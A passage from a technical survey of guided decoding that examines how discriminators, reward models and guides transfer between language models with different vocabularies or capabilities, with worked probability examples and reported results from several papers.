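Suppose the guide gives "world" 60% and "there" 40%, while the base model gives "wor" 10% and "there" 20%. The default rule drops any guide token that the base model splits, so "world" disappears and "there" ends up with 100%. An alternative rule assigns the score for "world" to its first piece, "wor". "Wor" then averages 35% and "there" 30%, or 54% and 46% after rescaling. This keeps the guide's preference for one more step, but it also raises the score of every other word that starts with "wor". At the next step, the guide receives "Hello wor"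 and may give "ld" almost no probability, as OLMo2-1B did.

The choice of rule can affect the results. DeepSeek-Math-7B refused 80.6% of the harmful requests in AdvBench with dropping and 93.8% with the first-piece rule. These figures are based on stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they don't measure safety directly.

With the default rule, Chawla and colleagues raised the refusal rate of Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench from 17.5% to 94.4%. Refusals of harmless requests that look harmful also rose, from 11.0% to 22.3%. The translated guidance applies only to the first six tokens of three drafts, and a small model then selects the safest completed draft. The whole procedure makes generation about five times slower.

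These results are weaker evidence for translation than they look, because starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase worked about as well without a guide or translation. A separate judge rated 99.0% of the fixed-phrase answers to AdvBench as harmless, compared with 98.3% for ALIGNBEAM. The fixed phrase also led to refusals of 23.7% of the harmless requests, compared with 22.3% for ALIGNBEAM. The comparison with a same-vocabulary pair doesn't show how much translation loses, because the base model in that pair, Qwen3-8B-Base, already refused 91.9% of the AdvBench requests on its own.

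*Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar translation for a trained guide. Like GenARM's reward model, the guide is a language model whose token probabilities serve as the reward. It has 1.5 billion parameters and discourages descriptions of things that aren't in the image. The paper reports comparable gains on LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and DeepSeek-VL2. The last two have different vocabularies from each other, so at least one of them must have needed the translation.

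Their rule multiplies the two models' probabilities instead of averaging them, which makes missing scores harder to handle. A token with no translated score still needs a factor. A factor of 0 would forbid the token, while a factor of 1 would favour it over every token with a real score, since probabilities are at most 1.

### Working byte by byte

Models with different vocabularies split text into different tokens, but the bytes that computers use to store the text are the same for every model, and each byte has only 256 possible values. ByteSampler, a method first posted by Hayase and colleagues in June 2025, converts a language model that predicts tokens into one that predicts the next byte.

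For the text "Hello wor", the conversion finds every token sequence that could cover this text, including "Hello" followed by "wor", "world" or "work". It then adds up the model's probabilities for each possible next byte, so "world" counts towards "l" and "work" towards "k". A model that splits "world" into "wor" and "ld" also ends up with a probability for "l", so a program can combine the two models directly. The conversion loses only the probability that a model gives to token sequences its own tokenizer would never produce. On English text, it raised the prediction error of OLMo2-1B slightly, from 0.85 to 0.87 bits per character.

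The method slows generation. The word "world" with its leading space takes six steps instead of one or two. English text averages about 4.5 characters per OLMo2 token, so generation takes roughly 4.5 times as many steps. The method also works only with byte-pair encoding, the tokenizer type that most current open models use.

Hayase and colleagues tested it by guiding Llama-3.1-8B, which had not been tuned to follow instructions, with the difference between the tuned and untuned versions of OLMo2-1B. They used the same kind of ratio as weak-to-strong search and applied it to every byte.

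| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Tuned OLMo2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 55.3% | 51.9% | 76.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 27.8% | 35.2% | 59.5% |

The guided model beat both of the others by a wide margin. On the knowledge test, however, the unguided model scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Much of the gain on this test probably comes from getting Llama to reason and answer in the expected format, rather than from knowledge in the smaller model.

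ByteSampler could convert the guides in GeDi and GenARM, because they are language models. NADO's discriminator is harder to convert, because it estimates success rather than predicting the next token. To score "Hello worl", a program would have to average the discriminator's estimates for all the tokens that could follow "Hello" and begin with " worl", weighted by their probabilities under the source model, so the source model would have to run as well.

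If the discriminator will be used for a long time, changing its vocabulary once may take less compute than translating at every step. *TokAlign* (2025) does this for language models by matching each token in the new vocabulary to the most similar token in the old one and copying that token's parameters. Further training adjusts the input and output layers, then the whole model. A discriminator could be converted in the same way, but it would need new training labels, which might as well be collected from the new base model.

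## Is a discriminator that is exact for one model right for another?

A shared vocabulary ensures that a discriminator's scores reach the right tokens, but the scores themselves can still be wrong. The success probability is an average over the ways in which one particular model might finish the text:

$$R_p(y_{\le t})=\sum_{w}p(w\mid y_{\le t})\,C(y_{\le t}w)$$

where $w$ runs over all possible endings. The checker $C$ stays the same when the discriminator moves to another model, but $p$ changes. The notation of Meng and colleagues reflects this, with the base model as a subscript of $R$.

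### Two models and one grammar

Model A is the model in the binary-digit example. It writes every digit at random, so after a first 0 it completes 00000 with probability 1/16. Model B differs from A only after a first 0, when it writes each further 0 with probability 90%, so its success probability there is $0.9^4\approx 0.656$. Both models always pass after a first 1.

Exact conditioning should therefore make B open with 0 about 39.6% of the time (0.656 / 1.656). With A's discriminator, which is exact for A, B opens with 0 only 5.9% of the time. Both discriminators rule out the dead ends, so all the outputs are valid and the error can't be detected from the pass rate.

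For each kind of guidance, the table shows the KL divergence of each model's correct distribution from its actual one.

| Guidance | First digit is 0 | Divergence, model A | Divergence, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Masking | 50% | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| A's discriminator | 5.9% | 0 | 0.49 |
| B's discriminator | 39.6% | 0.31 | 0 |

Transferring discriminators between two models can help one and harm the other. For model B, the discriminator that is exact for model A is much worse than a plain mask. By this measure, it is also worse than no guidance, although 17% of B's unguided outputs fail. However, B's discriminator brings A closer to its target than masking does.

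A discriminator that reads only the state of the parser has the same problem. After a first 0, the parser is in the same state whichever model wrote the digit, but the right estimate is 1/16 for A and 0.656 for B. Özgü and colleagues therefore fit their correction separately for each model, and say that a different language model requires retraining the correction on samples from that model.

### When transfer is exact

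The conditions below follow from the token rule by simple algebra and are not taken from a published paper. Let $S$ be the source model and $T$ the target model. The transferred discriminator multiplies $p_T$ by $R_S$ where it should multiply by $R_T$. After rescaling, the result is still correct if the ratio

$$\frac{R_S(y_{<t},v)}{R_T(y_{<t},v)}$$

is the same for every token $v$ that could lead to a pass. The ratio may differ from one prefix to the next, but it must not differ between the candidates at any one prefix.

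In the simplest case, two models give the next token different probabilities but continue the same way after it. Suppose a third model writes 0 first 90% of the time and then writes random digits. A's discriminator is exact for this model and correctly lowers that rate to 36%, because the success probability depends only on what comes after the candidate token, and the target model supplies its own probability for that token.

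A discriminator also transfers perfectly if it overestimates every continuation's chance of success by the same factor. Suppose every program must end with a certain closing line, which the source model always writes and the target model omits half the time, regardless of the preceding code. Until that line, every estimate is twice as high as it should be for the target model, and the factor of two cancels when the guided probabilities are normalized.

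A constant factor between the two models' success probabilities doesn't cancel where the text could end, because a complete, valid output has a success probability of 1 for every model. Suppose the target model is equally likely to stop with a valid output or to continue, and its output would be valid 30% of the time if it continued. To sample correctly from its valid outputs, it should stop 77% of the time. If the source model's output would be valid 60% of the time after continuing, its discriminator makes the target stop only 63% of the time. A discriminator trained for a stronger model can therefore make a weaker one continue too often.

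A discriminator's prediction also transfers when the prefix has already settled whether the text meets the requirement. Once a forbidden word has appeared, the success probability is 0 for any model, and once the only required keyword has appeared, it is 1. Before then, the probability depends on how likely the particular model is to write that word.

Blockwise guidance is less sensitive to inaccurate scores because it uses only their order. Both discriminators in the example give higher scores to blocks that start with 1, so using either one would always lead to the same choice of block. Squaring every estimate would also leave blockwise guidance unchanged, but it would make tokenwise guidance much stronger.

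Other uses need the actual probabilities. Examples are the soft rule, which aims for a chosen pass rate, and a safety filter with a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the filter wrongly lets through a token whose true value is 0.2 if the source model's value is 0.4.

A third such use is deciding how many answers to sample. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) did this with process reward models, which are discriminators that score a partial solution after each reasoning step. They used a discriminator's estimate for each question to draw up to 64 answers, aiming for a 99% chance that at least one was right. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, six language models solved between 23% and 80% of the questions in one try. The discriminator's input does not identify the model that will answer, and its estimates led to about one sample per question for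 all six.

Park and colleagues then retrained the scorer's output layer on each model's own continuations and used deliberately cautious estimates. The average rose to 15 samples per question for the strongest model and 41 for the weakest, Llama-3.2-1B. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy was 23% with the original estimates, 46% with the new ones and 48% with all 64 samples. A mismatch between models doesn't explain all of this difference, because one sample per question was too few even for the strongest model.

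### When passing depends on skill

Whether a proof or program succeeds can depend heavily on how well the model completes what it has begun, so the ratio between two models' success probabilities can easily differ from one candidate to the next.

Suppose a programming task can be solved with a short recursion or a longer loop, and both models choose each approach half the time. The strong model passes 90% of the time with the recursion and 60% with the loop. The weak model passes 5% of the time with the recursion and 40% with the loop. The table shows the pass rates when guidance affects only the choice of approach.

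| Model | No guidance | Its own discriminator | The other model's discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 75% | 78% | 63% |
| Weak | 23% | 36% | 19% |

Each model does worse with the other's exact discriminator than with none. The strong model's estimates steer the weak one towards a recursion it can't finish, and the weak model's estimates steer the strong one away from its best approach. Unlike in the grammar example, the error lowers the pass rate.

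Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split a scorer's total error into two parts. With $\hat R$ for the learned estimate,

$$\hat R-R_T=(\hat R-R_S)+(R_S-R_T)$$

The first part is training error, which more data can reduce. The second is the gap between the models, which would remain even if the discriminator were exact for the model it was trained on. The two parts can partly cancel, so a less accurate discriminator may happen to transfer better.

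One scorer was trained on partial solutions to visual maths problems. On new problems similar to those in its training, its estimates were compared with the success rates of the model that had supplied its labels, and the errors centred on zero. When a weaker model with two billion parameters finished the solutions, the estimates were too high on average. This fits the formula, but the two tests used different sets of problems, so the change of model may not account for the whole shift.

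Park and colleagues also report that overestimation is worse for weaker models, but their results support this only on the easier problems. On MATH500, the average gap between estimated and actual success was 28 percentage points for Llama-3.2-1B and 10 for the stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, the gap was 24 points for Llama-3.2-1B and 51 for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model that solved far more of them. Each model continued its own partial solutions, so the text differed as well as the model. The stronger model's failed attempts probably looked more convincing. Having both models finish the same partial solutions would separate the two effects.

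Lowering the estimates is a natural remedy when the target model is weaker than the source. Qiao and colleagues combine several scorers and give more weight to those with lower estimates. If the target is stronger, this adjustment goes in the wrong direction. In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) instead learn a range of plausible success probabilities from the scorer's hidden states. They found that this improved calibration when the scorer already ranked solutions reliably. A correction that only stretches or shrinks the scale can't help with the recursion and the loop, because it leaves their order unchanged.

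### How large the error can be

The error bound for an imperfect discriminator also applies when a discriminator that is exact for one model is used on another. The factor $\delta$ is then the largest ratio, in either direction, between the two models' success probabilities for the same prefix. For A and B, $\delta$ is 0.656 divided by 1/16, or about 10.5. For five digits, the bound is 28, while the actual divergence is 0.49.

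The tighter version of the bound, which doesn't grow with length, usually doesn't apply to the target model. It requires each estimate to equal the average of the estimates one token later, weighted by the target model's probabilities. A's estimate after a first 0 is 0.0625, but the average one digit later is 0.1125 under B's probabilities. Penalizing inconsistency during training doesn't prevent this, because the penalty uses the source model's probabilities.

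A more useful bound looks only at differences between candidates. At each step, take the ratio $R_S/R_T$ for every token that could lead to a pass, and let $s_t$ be the largest of these ratios divided by the smallest, in the worst case over prefixes of that length. Hoeffding's lemma then gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_T^*\,\|\,q)\le\sum_t\frac{(\ln s_t)^2}{8}$$

where $q_T^*$ is the target model's correct distribution and $q$ is the one that the transferred discriminator produces. A common factor makes $s_t=1$ and adds nothing. In the example only the first digit contributes, and the bound is 0.69.

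Sequential Monte Carlo can correct the remaining error without retraining, since its weights use the target model's own probabilities. Dang and colleagues use it because their forecasts, which come from a hidden Markov model, only approximate the language model's success probabilities. In their function-calling test with 16 drafts, using a forecast model with 1,024 states instead of 16,384 lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Forecast quality mattered more with fewer drafts.

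A forecast that is far too low is harder to correct. When A's discriminator guides B, drafts that start with 0 need 10.5 times the weight of the others, but only 5.9% of drafts start that way. With eight drafts, there is a 62% chance that none of them starts with 0, in which case reweighting can't correct the error.

### Letting an aligned model finish the text

*Transfer Q⋆* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) addresses another mismatch between a forecast and the model that actually writes the rest of the text. Controlled Decoding estimates the expected reward if the unguided base model finishes the text, but guidance will also affect the later tokens. Forecasting with the base model is correct for exact conditioning with a checker, because Bayes' rule requires the base model's own continuations. If the goal is the highest reward, however, the forecast should describe how a model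 that is good at earning the reward would finish.

Their method gets such continuations from a model that someone has already fine-tuned to score well on the reward, called an aligned model. At each step it does the following:

1. Take ten likely next tokens from the aligned model.
2. Append each one to the text and let the aligned model write the rest of the answer.
3. Score each complete answer with the reward model.
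4. Multiply the aligned model's probability for each token by $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $r$ is the score and $\alpha$ sets the strength, and choose the next token from the result.

Here the aligned model supplies both the token probabilities and the continuations, so they match, and no discriminator is moved between models. The 17-string example shows why this matters. If an aligned model already writes each valid string equally often, its success probability is 1 after either first digit, so exact conditioning correctly leaves its distribution unchanged. If we used those same estimates with model A's token probabilities, they would act as a mask, and 00000 would again appear half the time.

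Often the available model was aligned with a different reward, $r_{\text{BL}}$. Chakraborty and colleagues then reweight its continuations, using the fact that the ideal model for the wanted reward $r$ is

$$\rho_r(y)\;\propto\;\rho_{\text{BL}}(y)\,e^{(r(y)-r_{\text{BL}}(y))/\beta}$$

where $\rho_{\text{BL}}$ is the aligned model and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty in its training. This assumes that the training reached its exact optimum, which real fine-tuning doesn't. In tests with artificially altered rewards, the version without this reweighting did poorly, so continuations from a model with other goals were not good enough as they stood.

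When the rewards matched, GPT-4 rated the method's answers at least as good as the aligned model's in 70% to 77% of comparisons, and at least as good as those of a simplified Controlled Decoding in 65% to 67%. These figures count ties in the method's favour, so two equally good methods would also score above 50%. The simplified baseline had no trained discriminator, so the second result is little evidence of how the method would compare with a baseline that had a well-trained one.

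### Showing the value model who will answer

A discriminator could instead take information about the target model as an input. A similar mismatch arises in reinforcement learning, where each update changes the model and leaves its value model slightly out of date. *TPPO* (2026) reports that standard value models fail to track these changes even when they train alongside a single model.

*V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a value model that needs no retraining for a new language model. Its input is a new question and 256 earlier questions, each marked with whether the language model answered it correctly. An embedding model turns the questions into vectors, and a small trained adapter extracts the relevant features. TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions from small tables of examples, then estimates the chance that the language model will answer the new question correctly.

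During training, the value model can take a shortcut and lower its loss by predicting the language model's average success rate for every question, because the 256 results already show how strong the language model is overall. Zhang and colleagues counter this with a second loss that compares the scores for two questions, one that the language model solved and one that it failed. Any bias shared by all the scores for that language model cancels in the comparison, just as a common factor cancels in guidance.

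V0 was tested on saved versions of three language models from different points in their training, using questions it had not seen. About 70% of the time, it gave a higher score to a question that a model usually solved than to one the model usually failed, compared with 51% to 56% for ordinary value models. When two versions of a language model performed differently on the same question, V0 identified the better one 80% to 90% of the time. A predictor could do well on this second test just by favoring the version that is stronger overall.

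The estimates are too coarse for guidance. Their mean squared error was 0.14 to 0.17, a typical error of about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The labels came from ten attempts per question, so sampling noise contributes at most 0.025 to the mean squared error.

V0 also predicts only at the prompt, before the model has written anything. Exact conditioning doesn't need that estimate, but the estimate is useful for the soft rule, for deciding how many answers to sample, and for choosing which of several models should answer. Zhang and colleagues test this last use, among others, and leave token-level predictions to future work.

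Extending V0 to prefixes would probably require more informative examples. Its record contains questions and results but no answers, so it can't distinguish two models that fail equally often after different openings. If the record included the answers, A and B would be easy to tell apart. Of 256 strings from either model, about 128 would start with 0, and about 8 of those would pass if the model were A, compared with 84 if it were B.

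## What have the transfer experiments found?

Measuring how much a discriminator loses when it is moved to another model requires three results on that target model: one without guidance, one with the moved discriminator, and one with a discriminator trained in the same way for the target (the retrained control). Suppose the pass rate is 40% without guidance and 50% with the moved discriminator. If the retrained control reaches 51%, the move lost only one percentage point, but if it reaches 80%, the move lost three quarters of the possible gain. Researchers have attached guides to new models since 2021, but they have nearly always published only the first two results.

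### Guides without a source model

GeDi and DExperts, both published in 2021, used small GPT-2 models to make larger GPT-2 models and GPT-3 write less toxic text. GeDi compares one small model's predictions under two class codes. DExperts, by Liu and colleagues, fine-tunes two small models, one on texts with the wanted attribute and one on texts without it, and adds the difference between their logits to the base model's logits.

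These guides worked on models many times their size, but this is not transfer in the strict sense, because they learned from labelled texts without using a base model. Their predictions describe how the labelled texts continue, so they fit no base model exactly, and there is no result on an original model to compare with the results on other models.

The same is true of the toxicity scorers that Troshin and colleagues trained on two million online comments. Besides their GPT-2 tests, they used a scorer based on TinyLlama, which has about one billion parameters, to guide Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All three models share a tokenizer. The one-pass scorer again matched the slower scorer it was trained to copy in the trade-off between toxicity and fluency. They froze the scorer's token vectors during training, hoping this would help with tokens missing from the training texts.

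A discriminator for toxicity is probably one of the easiest to transfer between models. An insult is toxic whichever model writes it, and it makes the output toxic almost regardless of what the rest says.

### Controlled Decoding on new base models

Mudgal and colleagues wanted to know how often a company that frequently changed its base model would have to retrain a scorer. They took scorers trained for PaLM 2-XXS with Bellman targets and used them unchanged on other Google models. The length scorer guided PaLM 2-S, and the scorer for helpfulness and harmlessness guided PaLM 2-XS. In both tests, guidance performed on par with best-of-K, the strongest baseline.

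Best-of-K is a demanding baseline here because it makes no forecasts that a change of base model could make less accurate. But comparing the scorers with it doesn't show how much performance they lost in the transfer. Guidance for helpfulness and harmlessness did worse than best-of-K on PaLM 2-XXS, the model the scorers were trained for, but matched it on PaLM 2-XS. Since moving a scorer should not improve it, either best-of-K gained less on the new model or the measurements are noisy. In both cases, best-of-K is a poor substitute for a scorer trained for PaLM 2-XS, which Mudgal and colleagues did not train.

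A third test applied the scorer for helpfulness and harmlessness to a version of PaLM 2-XXS fine-tuned with DPO. Blockwise guidance with K = 8 on this model did about as well as with K = 32 on the original model, at the same total KL divergence of about 5. The fine-tuning accounts for half of that divergence, which explains why guidance needed fewer samples. With K = 4, blockwise guidance and best-of-K did equally well on the fine-tuned model. This test involved the smallest change of base model in any of the experiments, since the target was fine-tuned from the source.

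### Portable Reward Tuning

A company that has fine-tuned a model for some task has to repeat the work whenever it adopts a newer model. Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Portable Reward Tuning*, proposed storing the effect of fine-tuning in a separate network that can be attached to the next model. They call this network a reward model, and train it as follows:

1. Make a copy of the source model. The copy becomes the reward model, and its output is one number for each token in the vocabulary.
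2. For each position in a training text, add these numbers to the log-probabilities of the frozen source model and apply softmax.
3. Compute the cross-entropy loss for the token that actually comes next in the text.
4. Adjust only the reward model to reduce the loss.

The training texts and the loss are the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. With $r$ for the reward, the guided distribution is

$$\pi(v\mid y_{<t})\;\propto\;p(v\mid y_{<t})\,e^{r(y_{<t},v)}$$

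and moving to a new model means replacing $p$. The reward model reads only the text, so the new model can have any architecture. It does need the same vocabulary, like other guides that score every token at once.

This reward is the correction that turns the source model's predictions into those of the training texts, not a success probability, and a different model may need a different correction. Suppose the source model gives the right next token a probability of 20%, while the training texts contain it 80% of the time. The reward has to multiply the token's odds by 16. A newer model might already give that token 80% on its own. Applying the same factor raises it to 98.5%, well above the 80% in the training texts. If the token is the best choice, though, this overshoot doesn't harm accuracy and may improve it.

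Chijiwa and colleagues prove that small changes in the base model have limited effects on the guided model. If the KL divergence of the new model's next-token distribution from the old one's is at most $\varepsilon$, the two guided distributions differ by at most an amount of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. (One step of the proof doesn't account for terms that can be negative, but a larger constant fixes this.) The constant grows with the largest factor by which the reward raises any token's probability, so the guarantee is weak when guidance is strong. The guarantee is also only that the new guided model will resemble the old one, while people usually change models to get a better one.

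The main language experiments used Tulu v2, a large collection of instructions with good responses. Chijiwa and colleagues trained rewards on small models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families and attached them to larger or newer models with the same vocabulary. They tested the combined models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on IFEval, which uses programs to check whether answers follow instructions such as word limits.

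The baseline was emulated fine-tuning, a 2024 method by Mitchell and colleagues. It fine-tunes the small model itself and guides the new model with the ratio of the tuned version's probabilities to the untuned version's, as weak-to-strong search does. It therefore runs three models at once, while Portable Reward Tuning runs two. The two methods were about equally accurate. With the same reward, better target models generally gave better results. Chijiwa and colleagues also fine-tuned each target model directly, but they treat this as an ideal and claim only to match emulated fine-tuning.

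The table shows the time per generated token in milliseconds. A directly fine-tuned target would run at the unguided speed.

| Source and target | Unguided | Emulated fine-tuning | Portable Reward Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B to 13B | 26.0 | 39.8 | 27.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3 8B | 17.1 | 24.4 | 22.7 |

Running one extra model should add about half as much time as running two. Here it added about an eighth as much for the first pair and three quarters as much for the second, so the saving seems to depend heavily on how the models run on the hardware. Training takes longer than ordinary fine-tuning because the frozen source model also has to run. In experiments on image classifiers, each training step took 21% to 30% longer and used 2% more memory.

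One example suggests that the reward transfers a habit of working step by step, which helps almost any model. Given a maths problem, Llama 3 8B answered "18" without showing any work. With a reward trained on Llama 3.2 1B, it wrote out its reasoning and reached the correct answer, 21. At one point the model would have written a final answer of 33 without the reward, which shifted it to "6", the start of an intermediate step. The reward is unlikely to have improved the larger model's arithmetic, because it was trained on a model with only one billion parameters.

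On HumanEval, a set of programming problems whose solutions are checked by running tests, the rewards helped within the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. In the Falcon 3 family, a reward trained on the 1B model made the 7B and 10B models perform worse than they did without guidance. Chijiwa and colleagues point out that tuning had hardly improved the 1B model's own programming, so the reward had learned nothing useful about code and acted as noise. Testing the reward on its source model first would have made this failure easy to predict.

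Chijiwa and colleagues also tried a penalty that keeps the rewards for different tokens close together, because they expected such rewards to suit more models. The rewards became less accurate when used alone, but the guided models did not get worse and sometimes improved. The best penalty strength varied with the task and the model, so they do not consider the penalty practical yet.

### From small models to much larger ones

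An earlier paper, *Transferable Post-training via Inverse Value Learning* (2024), describes a value model that adjusts a base model's logits. A value model trained with a 7B base model and moved to a 13B one matched full fine-tuning at following instructions. In a smaller test, a value model trained with a 1.1B base model guided a 7B one. Giving the value model the base model's logits as an extra input helped slightly on the 1.1B model but made no significant difference on the 7B model.

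Xu and colleagues tested GenARM over a much wider range of sizes. They trained a 7B reward model from Tulu 2 7B on preference pairs and used it to guide the 7B, 13B and 70B models in the same family. An automated judge compared each method's answers to 805 prompts with the unguided 7B model's answers. Guidance beat DPO fine-tuning at 7B, nearly matched it at 13B, and achieved more than 70% of its improvement at 70B. Guidance also beat best-of-16 at every size and used much less computation.

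GenARM did better than DPO at 7B, so the method itself probably does not explain its decline relative to DPO at 70B. The reward model may have been too small, or it may have suited the 7B model better than the others. Guiding the 70B base model with a 70B reward model would help separate these explanations, but Xu and colleagues trained only 7B reward models because the experiment was meant to avoid large-scale training. They also found that a 7B reward model improved the helpfulness and harmlessness of Alpaca 65B, though they lacked the resources to train the competing methods at that size.

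GenARM trains its reward model on preference pairs without using any base model's probabilities, so the only model that could be called the reward model's source is the one whose weights it started from.

### Universal Reasoner: rewards from checked answers

Most of these guides learned from demonstrations or preferences. In *Universal Reasoner*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead trained their guide, UniR, on maths problems, using a rule that compares the final answer with the correct one. UniR is a small language model whose token probabilities multiply those of the base model, as in GenARM with $\beta=1$.

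During training, the guided model writes eight answers to each problem. Training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely, changing only the small model's weights. Using the guided model's own answers removes a weakness of GenARM, whose reward model does not account for how often the base model reaches a good ending after each token. But it also means that the small model's guidance reflects the source model's strengths and weaknesses.

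Kim and colleagues prove that a fully trained guide reproduces the ideal token-level values for its source model, up to a constant for each prefix that doesn't affect guidance. The proof assumes that training balances reward against KL divergence from the base model. But they set the KL penalty to zero in their experiments, so the guide could learn anything that led to more correct answers.

The results are average scores on five maths benchmarks. The first two rows show each guide on its source model, and the last two show the same guides on larger models from the same family.

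| Guide | Base model | Unguided | Guided | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 33.7 | 42.7 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | 24.7 | 33.3 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 14B | 51.1 | 53.6 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7 | 35.5 | 1.8 |

The guides therefore kept about a quarter of their gains on the larger models. The mismatch between guide and model may not explain the whole drop, because larger models can already solve many of the problems that a small guide helps with. The decoding settings also differed: the experiments on the source models sampled at a temperature of 0.6, while those on the larger models always took the most likely token. Still, Llama 3.1 8B gained far less than Qwen2.5 3B, even though both had the same unguided average and so the same room to improve.

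Kim and colleagues also trained a 1.5B guide with Qwen2.5 7B as the base model. The pair averaged 49.7, slightly better than fine-tuning all of the 7B model with the same rewards (48.9). Running the guide trained with the 3B model on that same 7B model would give the missing comparison between a transferred guide and one trained for the model it guides.

UniR's comparison with RAST (Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring transfer loss. RAST trains a small model on its own with reinforcement learning, then guides a larger one with the difference between the trained and untrained versions. With a 1.5B model guiding Qwen2.5 3B, RAST raised the average from 33.7 to 36.3. With UniR's guide, which is the same size but was trained together with the 3B model, the average reached 42.7. We would expect a gap like this 6.4-point one if training with the target matters a lot, but the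 two methods also differ in how they train and combine the models, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure transfer loss.

A guide can also contribute a lot without any such training. Kim and colleagues took DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had learned to reason by imitating a much larger one, and used it directly as a guide for Qwen2.5 3B. Alone, the guide averaged 32.8 and Qwen2.5 3B averaged in the mid-thirties. Together they averaged 43.7, and training the guide with the 3B model raised this to 46.9, so most of the benefit came from combining two models with different abilities. A small guide can therefore improve a base model by being good at the task, without predicting anything about the base model. This kind of help should transfer to other models better than a prediction does.

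A 0.5B guide trained only on written problems also improved Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a model that accepts images, on two sets of problems with diagrams. But transfer to a model with a different vocabulary failed. A Llama guide, connected to a Qwen model by an automatic mapping between their tokens, lowered the average from 35.6 to 18.3. An untrained Llama model lowered it further, to 12.7. Kim and colleagues take the difference as a sign that some reasoning ability transferred.

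### Value-Guided Search: a forecast for a small model

In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) transferred a discriminator with 1.5 billion parameters from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to the 7B and 14B models in the same series. The discriminator estimates the probability that a partial solution to a maths problem will end in the right answer.

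To train this discriminator, Wang and colleagues collected 14 solutions to each of about 45,000 problems from models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They cut each solution off at four random points, had the 1.5B model finish it from each point, and checked the answers with a program. The discriminator was therefore trained on text by much larger models, but it learned only how often the 1.5B model succeeds when continuing that text. When the discriminator is used on a larger model, unfamiliar text is less of a problem, but the larger model's chance of success from a given point still differs from the 1.5B model's.

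The discriminator guides generation in blocks of 4,096 tokens. The search maintains several partial solutions, samples two continuations of each, and keeps the continuation with the higher discriminator estimate. A vote among the finished solutions, weighted by the discriminator's estimates, decides the final answer. The baseline is a simple majority vote among independent solutions. The table shows average accuracy on four high-school competitions with 30 problems each.

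| Base model | Solutions per problem | Majority vote | Guided search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B (source) | 256 | 39.7% | 45.7% | 6.0 |
| 7B | 128 | 50.5% | 56.4% | 5.9 |
| 14B | 64 | 59.6% | 61.0% | 1.4 |

The discriminator helped the 7B model as much as it helped its source model, and the 7B model improved in all four competitions. The 14B model's accuracy rose by about six points in two competitions and by one point in a third, but fell from 67.0% to 59.6% on AIME 2025. Across all 120 problems, the 14B model's net gain was fewer than two extra problems solved.

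Wang and colleagues suspect that the 14B model's solutions are becoming too unlike the training data, and recommend retraining on completions from similarly capable models. That is plausible, but the number of solutions per problem also fell by half at each step, so the search had fewer candidates to choose from. The final vote further complicates the comparison, because a discriminator can weight finished solutions well even if it is poor at choosing between unfinished ones. On the 1.5B model, weighting the votes of independent solutions by the discriminator's estimates raised accuracy to 43.2% without any search, which was more than half of the total gain.

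### Scorers that misjudge another model's solutions

In the same experiments, transfer failed in the other direction, when scorers built for other models guided the 1.5B model. Wang and colleagues tried two well-known process reward models, each with seven billion parameters. Math-Shepherd learned from sampled completions of each reasoning step, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM learned from another model's judgments of the steps.

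| Scorer | Accuracy with guided search |
|---|---|
| None (majority vote) | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 40.2% |
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 41.6% |
| Preference-style scorer, 1.5B, same data as the discriminator | 42.3% |
| Discriminator trained on this model's completions, 1.5B | 45.7% |

Despite being almost five times as large, the two process reward models barely improved on a vote that uses no scorer. Wang and colleagues think this is because DeepSeek's models write thousands of tokens of exploration and self-correction, whereas earlier scorers learned from short, tidy solutions. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that such scorers overestimate other models' chances of success.

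This is one of the few cases that compare a discriminator trained for the guided model with scorers transferred from other models, using the same guided model and search. The first leads the transferred scorers by 4.1 and 5.5 points. However, it also leads by 3.4 points over a preference-style scorer that was trained on the same data with a Bradley–Terry loss and was not transferred. Differences in training method could therefore account for much of its lead over the transferred scorers.

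### The results side by side

The table lists the main tests, including two from the earlier discussion of models with different vocabularies. "None" in the second column means that the guide was trained without using any base model's outputs or probabilities.

| Guide | Source | Target | Property | Same vocabulary | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi, DExperts | None | Larger GPT-2, GPT-3 | Toxicity | Yes | Unguided | Less toxic |
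| One-pass toxicity scorer | None | Llama 2 7B, 13B | Toxicity | Yes | Slower scorer | On par |
| Controlled Decoding | PaLM 2-XXS | PaLM 2-S | Length | Probably | Best-of-K | On par |
| Controlled Decoding | PaLM 2-XXS | PaLM 2-XS | Helpful, harmless | Probably | Best-of-K | On par |
| Controlled Decoding | PaLM 2-XXS | Its DPO version | Helpful, harmless | Yes | Best-of-4 | On par |
| Inverse value learning | 7B model | 13B model | Instructions | Yes | Fine-tuning | Matched |
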